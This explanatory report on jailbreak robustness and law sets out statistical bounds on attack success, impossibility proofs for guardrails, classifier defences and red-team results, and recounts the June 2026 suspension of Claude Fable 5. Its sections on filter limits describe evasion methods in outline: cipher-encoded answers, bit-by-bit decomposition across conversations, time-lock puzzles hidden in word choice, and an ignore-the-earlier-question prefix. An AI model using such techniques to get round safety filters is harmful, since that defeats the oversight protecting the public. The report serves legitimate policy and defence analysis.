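Even if N jailbreak attempts all fail, the true success rate could be above zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 3/N. For example, 300 failed attempts give an upper bound of about 1%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

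A rate of 0.1% per try may not be low enough, because an attacker with 1,000 tries still succeeds 63% of the time. To show that such an attacker has at most a 1% chance, testers would need to bound the rate at about 1 in 100,000 per try, which takes about 300,000 tries without a success. Human experts can't run that many tries, but automated tests can. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts.

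Timm and colleagues applied the same rule to the models on which they found no universal jailbreak. They calculated that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least about $14,000 to find one, if one existed. This figure depends on the size of the test as well as the safeguards. Under their formula, testing twice as many techniques without success would have roughly doubled it.

The bound is valid only if future attacks resemble the tested ones. But an attacker who learns from refusals drops what fails and develops what nearly works, so later attempts are not a random sample from the same set of attacks. FAR.AI left out such adaptive methods because running them on this scale would have cost too much, but notes that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems. Davies also finds that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. The bound could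 therefore be correct at the time of the test but wrong a month later, even if the developer has not changed the system.

### What a pass mark would have to specify

In a usable legal test, with numbers invented for illustration, five outside experts might spend a total of 200 hours trying to get help with biological weapons from the public version of a system, using any tools they like. The system would pass if they found no technique that got specific, usable answers to at least 75% of a private list of requests, and if it also answered at least 98% of a matched list of legitimate biology questions.

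Even then, drafters would have to say how experts qualify, who grades the answers, how much grading error is acceptable and which changes to the system require a new test. They would also need to account for chance. If the system blocks 10 of 500 legitimate questions, its measured blocking rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. Someone would have to justify the 200 hours too, because experiments can show how long a system resists attack, but the right requirement depends on who is likely to attack and how much harm they could do.

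FAR.AI has proposed a simpler pass mark, its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. A system meets it if "no known or readily discoverable instance" of a defined set of jailbreaks reliably gets practical help with weapons or cyberattacks. The set includes only attacks that other developers already defend against. Two of the four leading models that FAR.AI compared resisted every attack it tried, so the requirement seems practical. FAR.AI suggests that governments could use the standard in procurement, but says that passing does not certify a system as safe. A regulator could still reasonably treat failure as evidence of poor safeguards.

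The standard also sets no limit on false positives, so a developer could meet it by making the model refuse too much, for example by declining every question about chemistry. More subtly, the model could refuse any message that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Maple and colleagues point out that such a model could score better under attack than it does normally.

A developer that has the test prompts could also train its model to refuse them without fixing the underlying weakness. MLCommons therefore keeps its attack prompts secret, but publishes its method and error rates and lets authorised auditors examine the evidence. A regulator would probably have to do the same, although a company that failed would need some way to challenge a test it had not seen. Using new prompts in each round would make training on old ones less useful. To catch models that react only to the form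 of a message, testers could write harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks and count how many the model refuses.

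## Whether complete jailbreak robustness is possible

Any practical test of jailbreak robustness limits the attackers' time, tools or number of tries. A legislator may want a stronger guarantee, that no prompt can ever get past the system. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, May 2026) that nobody can build such a system. NIST publicised the paper a month later as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against prompts written to defeat them.

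### From Gödel's theorem to guardrails

Vassilev defines guardrails broadly to include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, restricting access, and monitoring use. Vassilev treats each of them as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The operator's policy marks some prompts as unacceptable, and the system is secure if attackers cannot make it depart from that policy. Vassilev treats the whole exchange as one process so that the argument also covers systems that check the answer instead of the prompt.

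The main theorem assumes that a prompt can be any text of any length, so the policy must block infinitely many prompts. If there were only finitely many, there would be a longest one. But putting a harmless question about the weather in front of it, with an instruction to ignore that question, would create a longer prompt that makes the same forbidden request.

Vassilev also assumes that human language is endlessly ambiguous. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a request for history, academic cryptography or instructions for an attack. Attackers can also hide a request in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of keyboard characters, or build up to it over a conversation. A finite set of rules would have to deal with all these ambiguities and disguises.

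In his incompleteness theorem of 1931, Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some truths about whole numbers unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which is about the length of computer programs. A very short program can print "ab" a million times, but a text with no pattern needs a program about as long as the text itself.

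The proof picks a number n and considers the statement "no program of n bits or fewer prints this prompt". There are only finitely many programs that short, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a valid proof for one of the prompts, and then prints that prompt. This search program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about 20 bits to write if n is a million. For a large enough n, the search program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program of n bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so there must be true statements about blocked prompts that the checker cannot verify. Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts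 will evade any policy.

### Gaps in the argument

The conclusion does not follow from the theorem. The unprovable truth is about the length of the shortest program that could print a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. In fact, the proof uses prompts from the set that the policy already blocks. For example, a filter that rejects every prompt containing the word "anthrax" blocks infinitely many prompts, even though nobody could prove the length of the shortest program for most of them.

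A system that refuses everything is another counterexample. The theorem applies to it, but nobody can jailbreak it. Vassilev's definition of alignment requires a system to process acceptable prompts, which would normally exclude this case, but the proof never uses that requirement. A valid impossibility proof would have to use it.

The proof does not use the ambiguity of language either, though ambiguity may be the better argument. A historian and a thief could send the same sentence about bank encryption, and no filter that receives only that sentence can tell them apart. The operator has to refuse both or answer both, so greater robustness means more false positives.

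Vassilev answers the objection that real prompts are limited in length with a second theorem, for finite prompts. But n is then bounded, so the size of the search program's fixed part matters. That part must include the checker, and the paper leaves its size "out of scope". A prompt of a million tokens, the word fragments that models process, has about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits. A safety classifier with a billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits. Unless someone could compress the classifier about 500-fold, the search program would be longer than any prompt it could print, and there would be no contradiction. Vassilev assumes there are far fewer guardrails than possible attacks, but even one guardrail can be a very large program.

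The paper's practical answer about length is more convincing. Nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits in the context window, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of only ten tokens.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a related limit on checking the programs that AI assistants write. If programs may run for only an hour, a gatekeeper can find out whether each one will take a forbidden action by running it for an hour in isolation. But a gatekeeper that is always right cannot be much faster on every program, because someone could write a program that runs the gatekeeper on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. A faster gatekeeper must sometimes be wrong or give no answer. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, such obstacles were rare, so the difficulty comes mainly from people who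 create it deliberately. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for very general AI systems, whose verifiers cannot be infallible, complete and fast at once.

### Behaviour that training reduces but does not remove

Earlier limit results say more about how language models work. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. The ill-behaved part has a starting share α, which training can make very small. They assume that the two parts produce clearly different text, so each further sentence typical of the ill-behaved part shifts the mixture towards it. The average size of the shift is at least β. A prompt of the following length, in sentences, is then enough to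 bring the model's behaviour within ε of a level that is bad by assumption:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Suppose the ill-behaved part starts with a share α of 1 in 500 million, β is 10 and ε is 0.01. By the formula, the attacker needs about 2.6 sentences. If further training makes the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only about 0.7 of a sentence more. The values of α and β in this example are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models.

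They also tested the idea on a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to behave well. They retrained a copy to show the opposite of a desired trait, such as agreeableness, and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. After roughly three sentences, the original began to behave like the copy. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

The result depends on the mixture describing a model reasonably well. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved part, so the experiments used a retrained copy as a substitute. They also tested personality and political opinions, which are quite different from detailed help with a weapon. The theorem does not apply if training removes a behaviour completely, and it covers only the model, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt or the answer. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length might help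 in theory, because attacks on better-trained models have to be longer. But with the numbers above, the limit would have to be a few sentences, which would make most work with a model impossible.

### Filtering by meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an external filter could do better. It starts with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general method can take any program and decide whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malware. So no filter can perfectly judge code by what it does. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but add that detecting malware is hard on real computers too.

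Glukhov and colleagues' next result also covers answers of limited length. Suppose a user tells the model to encode its answer, for example by shifting each letter three places in the alphabet. If the plain answer is forbidden, the encoded one should be too, because the user can decode it. A filter without the code cannot identify which harmless-looking texts are encoded versions of forbidden ones. They prove that, if the model can apply any such code, a consistent filter must permit either every answer or none.

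This standard is very strict, since it forbids a weather forecast merely because some code could turn it into a recipe for a bomb. The proof also assumes that the filter receives only the answer. A filter that also receives the request could detect the instruction to use a code, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not cover such filters.

Glukhov and colleagues describe another attack that can work even then, in which the user splits a forbidden task into harmless pieces and requests each one in a separate conversation. In the extreme case, the model may give only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", and the user asks for a forbidden text one bit at a time. At 8 bits a character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions, and every answer would look innocent. The attack requires a very capable model and weak checks on requests, and anyone monitoring the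 account could notice 8,000 questions of this kind. They therefore recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of relying on a better filter.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter normally has to use less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit the difference with a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. In a tiny example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip the squarings and calculate 2⁴ instead. If 77 is replaced by a number hundreds of digits long, there is no known fast way to find the factors, so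 everyone except the puzzle's setter has to do all the squarings in order.

An attacker can encrypt a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hide the result in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't. If such puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. Unlike Vassilev's proof, this one explicitly rules out the trivial solution of blocking every prompt, because the filter has to let innocent ones through.

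Ball and colleagues prove their theorem for a model that they designed to decode hidden requests, and they admit that its behaviour may be "contrived". The theorem shows that a filter that uses little compute cannot protect every possible model, but such a filter might still work on the models people use. Ball and colleagues reply that some past attacks started as theoretical curiosities. In 2016, for example, thieves used a seemingly contrived flaw to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

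Their result for filters that check answers holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it assumes that harm is very hard to recognise, as it might be in a business plan with subtle discriminatory effects. An expert can more easily judge instructions for a known weapon.

One way around the prompt result is to use a filter as capable as the model, as Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed for AI guardrails in 2025. Ball and colleagues object that if such a filter is trustworthy, the developer might as well use it instead of the model. Another option is to give the filter access to the model's internal workings. Ball and colleagues do not rule this out, and they conclude that safety requires something like it.

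### Defences with a proven guarantee

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds in practice, because an attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change instead of dropping to zero. The paper offers a weaker guarantee that allows for some chance that an attack survives the changes.

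Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly delete parts of the prompt instead. On a Llama 3 model, this reduced the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. Their guarantee covers all variants of a prompt within a certain number of changes.

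A simplified version shows why that number tends to be small. Suppose the defence makes many copies of a 100-word prompt, keeps 30 random words in each, and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. An attacker who changes one word affects 30% of the copies, which is too few to overturn a unanimous vote. Changing two words affects about 51%, which could be enough. If the defence keeps only 10 words per copy, it can withstand changes to six words, but the model must judge the request from a tenth of the text. In either case, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request or translates it.

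*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses defences of this general type theoretically and reports that its method also works against attackers who adapt to it. This is useful evidence, but it does not guarantee robustness against all attacks.

Complete verification is possible for a much simpler system. Glukhov and colleagues describe one that accepts only pre-approved requests and gives only pre-approved answers, so its operator could in principle check every combination. Such a system might suit a bank's customer service page, but it lacks the flexibility that people use general-purpose models for.

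### Existence and cost

Even with proof that a jailbreak exists, a regulator would not know how much it costs to find one. If one prompt in a billion worked and each try cost a cent, an attacker guessing at random would spend about $10 million on average, though real attackers usually do better than chance.

Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for jailbreaking a model. Wolf and colleagues do provide a method, but it requires a source of suitable text, such as a retrained copy of a similar model. Ball and colleagues' hidden prompts are easy to produce, but they work only on a model that can decode them. None of these results shows how hard it would be to break into a particular commercial system, which has to be measured by experiment.

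Vassilev compares unknown jailbreaks to "zero-day" flaws in ordinary software, which defenders do not know about until someone uses them. Finding and using zero-day flaws has often taken the resources of a state, but he thinks AI is harder to defend because people can express the same intent in so many ways.

### What this means for a legal duty

Even though Vassilev's proof has gaps, a law that simply required developers to prevent jailbreaks would be a bad rule. Developers of useful general-purpose models have no known way to show that they comply, and a single successful jailbreak would prove a violation. Every developer would probably be in breach, so enforcement would depend on whom the regulator chose to pursue. Developers could safely comply only by making their models refuse nearly everything or choose from a fixed set of answers.

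The proofs do not rule out a duty to make jailbreaks difficult, for example by requiring a system to withstand a stated amount of expert work, or a duty to search for jailbreaks and fix them within a stated time. A developer can meet both duties even if its system still has undiscovered weaknesses. Lawmakers would have to set the amount of work and the deadline without guidance from the proofs.

NIST advises organisations to stop treating security as "one and done". It recommends that they have red teams constantly looking for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails as soon as they find any, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. On Vassilev's view this work never ends, because each update leaves another finite set of guardrails. The aim is to make finding new jailbreaks take more resources than attackers have. He also warns that attackers who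 find a weakness in one company's system soon try it on others, which is a good reason for a law to require developers to share the weaknesses they find.

Continuous updating works only while the developer controls the system, so it cannot protect open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A legal duty to fix jailbreaks quickly would not help with those copies. A lawmaker would have to decide before release whether the model is safe enough without working safeguards.

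## How well defended models have resisted jailbreaks

To set a realistic legal requirement for how much jailbreaking effort safeguards must withstand, lawmakers need to know how much existing safeguards have withstood. Most of the published evidence concerns a few closed models. It comes from the companies that built the safeguards and from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

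### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built from two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the model's answer as the model writes it. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about what to block and allow, and use it to generate many training examples. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and retrain the classifiers.

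In the first trial, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a model with this defence. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), none of them found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the test questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four completed all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

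Nobody succeeded in the first trial, but a new group of attackers succeeded against the same kind of defence in the second. Although the two trials may not have used identical classifiers or pass marks, the results suggest that a test in which nobody succeeds is not reliable evidence of robustness.

### Anthropic's standard of May 2025

When Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that people could reasonably interpret this requirement in several ways. It found no good numerical target, because nobody could measure the risk that the safeguards were meant to reduce.

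It therefore interpreted the standard qualitatively. It would identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use such a weapon, and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It rejected stricter views that it had to block every possible route or make its safeguards 100% effective, because the costs would be out of proportion to the benefits.

The policy also listed seven criteria.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to do | What it published |
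|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it had mapped the routes to catastrophic misuse | A summary, without the details |
| Defence in depth | Build several layers, each able to catch what another misses | A description of its refusal training, classifiers and monitoring |
| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Results from the trials and from tests before release |
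| Rapid remediation | Show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly | A retraining experiment and a response plan |
| Monitoring | Say in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still acceptable | A list of changes to look for |
| Trusted users | Set rules for giving some customers a less restricted model | A description of its manual vetting |
| Third-party environments | Document how models on partners' systems would meet the same criteria | Nothing, for reasons of confidentiality |

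In arguing that it had met the standard, Anthropic assumed that a non-expert attacker would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, and so would need a universal jailbreak that did not make the answers much worse. When Anthropic first made the commitment, such jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. It now expected publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, because they would be hard to find and the company would usually fix them quickly.

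Anthropic acknowledged that the measures did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks and that protection was weaker if a small amount of help was enough to be dangerous. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that attackers need sustained help.

To test how quickly it could fix jailbreaks, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split them by date, and trained a classifier on variations of the older half. The success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although putting it into service could take days. In one set of advanced biology questions, the retraining also raised the share of harmless questions blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%.

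In another experiment, 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology tried to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a working jailbreak. The people with the jailbreak did no better than those with the internet, while those with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. This suggests the jailbreak made the model much less useful. But the groups were small, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would have the same effect.

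The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that universal jailbreaks had become much harder to find. It is weaker on how often they would be available, since "one day in every five to ten" was a forecast. Anthropic had also run its large trials on earlier classifiers. It warned that the ones it deployed might be less robust because they were smaller and set to block fewer harmless requests.

An outside assessor could accept all the evidence and still disagree about whether the obstacles were "significant". Legislators could more easily adopt the seven criteria, which at least specify the kinds of evidence a company should produce.

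### What UK government testers found in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* is less reassuring. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

However, finding a jailbreak had become harder. For one leading system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new one. UK AISI expected a novice to take far longer.

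The improvement in jailbreak resistance was mostly limited to biology. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers can block requests about biological weapons with relatively little harm to legitimate users, and several have put extra effort into doing so.

More capable models were not reliably more robust. In data that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into safeguards. If so, a legal requirement could improve the weakest systems, because their developers could adopt methods that already work elsewhere.

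### The improved classifiers of January 2026

The first classifiers added 23% to the computing cost and refused 0.38% of requests in real use, which limited how widely Anthropic could deploy them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of that design and three replacements.

The first replacement judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. The second adds a classifier that uses less compute to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first check uses the protected model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute because the model has already done the calculations. This check sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. Ball and colleagues had argued that safety would require this kind of access to a model's internal workings.

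The table shows how many serious jailbreaks testers found. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions about weapons with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
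| Answer judged with its question | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find and answered six of the eight questions. Because no jailbreak answered all eight, Cunningham and colleagues reported no universal jailbreak. But they also define the term more generally as a technique that works on a majority of questions in a field, and the serious jailbreak would meet that definition. It would also reach the 75% mark on FAR.AI's leaderboard, although FAR.AI grades answers differently. A law that forbade universal jailbreaks would have to specify the definition, since the same result could pass under one and fail under another.

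The comparison between versions is also less certain than it looks in the table. Testers would have expected about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts at the earlier design's rate. If attempts were independent, they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time at that rate, and about 48% of the time at the two-stage system's rate. The final version is clearly cheaper to run, but the trial can't show that it is more robust than the one before it.

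Bounty hunters found no jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version might have fared similarly against those experts.

Some jailbreaks get past the classifiers but make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned, because the losses varied so much that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduce performance less.

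### The models of 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI developed a stronger automated attack on closed models.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request the company had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final fix because the version it was given had a configuration error. OpenAI reported that the released version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found and verified.

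In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model with strong hacking abilities. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, UK AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Amazon researchers reported a separate jailbreak, which led the US government to act against the model.

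For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI fixed the ones that testers reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

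These results show that even very well-resourced developers had not made their newest models resistant to expert teams. They do not show that safeguards became weaker after January, because the tests differed. The classifier trials concerned weapons, while the later tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 concerned hacking, where safeguards must allow more legitimate work. The hours are not comparable either, since government specialists with good tools may accomplish more in six hours than bounty hunters do in hundreds.

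Public evidence on later models may be harder to get. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share the new models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). Gray Swan's November contest provides some newer evidence, but a law that relied on outside testers would have to guarantee them access.

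### The cost of a wider safety margin

A classifier typically scores each exchange for how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a cut-off. If an obvious request for a weapon scores 95 out of 100 and the cut-off is 80, an attacker has to disguise the request well enough to bring its score down to 80 or below. Lowering the cut-off to 50 makes this harder, but the classifier will then also block a vaccine researcher's question that scores 55.

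A wider safety margin makes a system more robust but blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic chose such a margin for Claude Fable 5, knowing that the safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests, as CNAS recounts. A better classifier can reduce this tradeoff by separating harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly. The January 2026 system refused far less real traffic than Anthropic's first classifiers and was cheaper to run.

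False positives can still be a serious problem for particular groups of users. The January system refused only 1 in 2,000 requests overall, but a classifier in Anthropic's 2025 retraining experiment blocked more than a fifth of the advanced biology questions in one set. The figures come from different classifiers and use different measures, but they show why a legal limit on false positives should name the users it is meant to protect.

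Companies can also give vetted users a less restricted model. Anthropic checks such customers by hand, and OpenAI has a programme for security professionals. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate model for them (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often*, 2026). These exemptions let a developer keep a wide safety margin for everyone else, but an attacker might steal a trusted customer's account or lie to pass the checks.

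Staffing is now probably a bigger obstacle than computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and the testers' 1,736 hours equal more than 43 full-time weeks. Anthropic also pays bounties of up to $26,000, hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, and needs staff to respond to what they find. A smaller company could buy some of this from a supplier, but would still need people who can fix its safeguards quickly.

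### November 2026: Anthropic pauses releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers against misuse. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

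This was nearly a year after Cunningham and colleagues described their classifiers as ready for practical use. The two statements are compatible, because a more capable model can do more harm if jailbroken and so needs stronger protection. A legal pass mark therefore cannot stay the same for long. If a law required every frontier model to resist jailbreaks for 50 hours, that requirement might be reasonable for one generation and too weak for the next.

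Anthropic could pause on its own judgement, but a regulator ordering a pause would have to specify how much jailbreak resistance a given capability requires and how far the classifiers fell short of it.

### Weaker safeguards and models with public weights

Not all developers protect their models this well. When the AI Security Institute compared recent systems, some resisted specialists for many hours, while others failed against basic jailbreaks that were easy to find. An attacker refused by a well-defended model can try a less protected one, provided it is capable enough. A requirement that applied to every developer would therefore do more good than further improvements by the best one.

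Models with public weights are harder to defend because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot restore them. UK AISI found that experts could break these models' safeguards very quickly. Removing dangerous material from the training data may help, since a model cannot easily provide information it was never trained on, and early results suggest that this can leave useful abilities intact. But UK AISI considered it unclear how well the method would work in practice.

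Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on closed models are useful, because once an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, attackers no longer need to jailbreak a closed model to get it. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

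A delay of a few months can still be useful. UK AISI calls it an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can use a new ability before it becomes widely available to attackers. Software companies could use the time to find and fix flaws in their products, for example. Preparing for a new biological threat may take much longer, so the same delay would help less.

### How much resistance a law could require

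Closed models from well-funded developers have resisted jailbreaks best, specifically for biological and chemical weapons. Their safeguards in these areas have stopped most people who tried to break them and made skilled attackers spend tens of hours. Government experts have still broken every system for which UK AISI has published a result, often within a working day. Even in 2026, UK AISI's experts needed only hours to break safeguards against cyber misuse.

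Whether a system passed a test based on hours would therefore depend greatly on who did the testing. Anthropic's January system might pass a 200-hour test by ordinary bounty hunters, since they spent far longer on it without finding a jailbreak that answered all the questions. The times UK AISI has reported suggest that most systems would fail the same test if its specialists ran it. Lawmakers could require fewer expert hours or accept less skilled testers, but passing either test would not show that a system could resist a determined professional.

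They would also have to decide how quickly developers must fix new weaknesses. Anthropic's plan allowed 1 to 10 days for many fixes and weeks or months for the hardest ones. A deadline of a few days for every jailbreak would therefore probably be unrealistic, even for a well-funded developer of closed models.

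## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the jailbreak severity scale

In June 2026 the US government forced a leading AI model offline because of a reported jailbreak. Neither the government nor the AI industry had an agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was, and the administration and the model's developer, Anthropic, disagreed about whether this one was dangerous. Anthropic and several other companies then began drafting a jailbreak severity scale.

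### From release to suspension

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

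On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday 12 June the government placed both models under export controls, which CNAS describes as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic could no longer give access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that night.

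On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### The two accounts

The administration maintained that Anthropic had refused to act. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the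 government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated and could have avoided the order by fixing it or pausing access.

An Anthropic source gave Axios a different account, saying the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

Both accounts are consistent with Anthropic leaving the model online until the order arrived. They conflict over how much officials had told the company by then, which matters because a company can hardly fix a jailbreak it cannot reproduce. CNAS notes that Anthropic described the evidence as only "verbal" before the government lifted the controls. A fix within hours was unlikely in any case, since Anthropic's 2025 plans allowed 1 to 10 days for many fixes. The practical choice that Friday was probably to pause access or accept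 the risk for a few days.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, even its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask.

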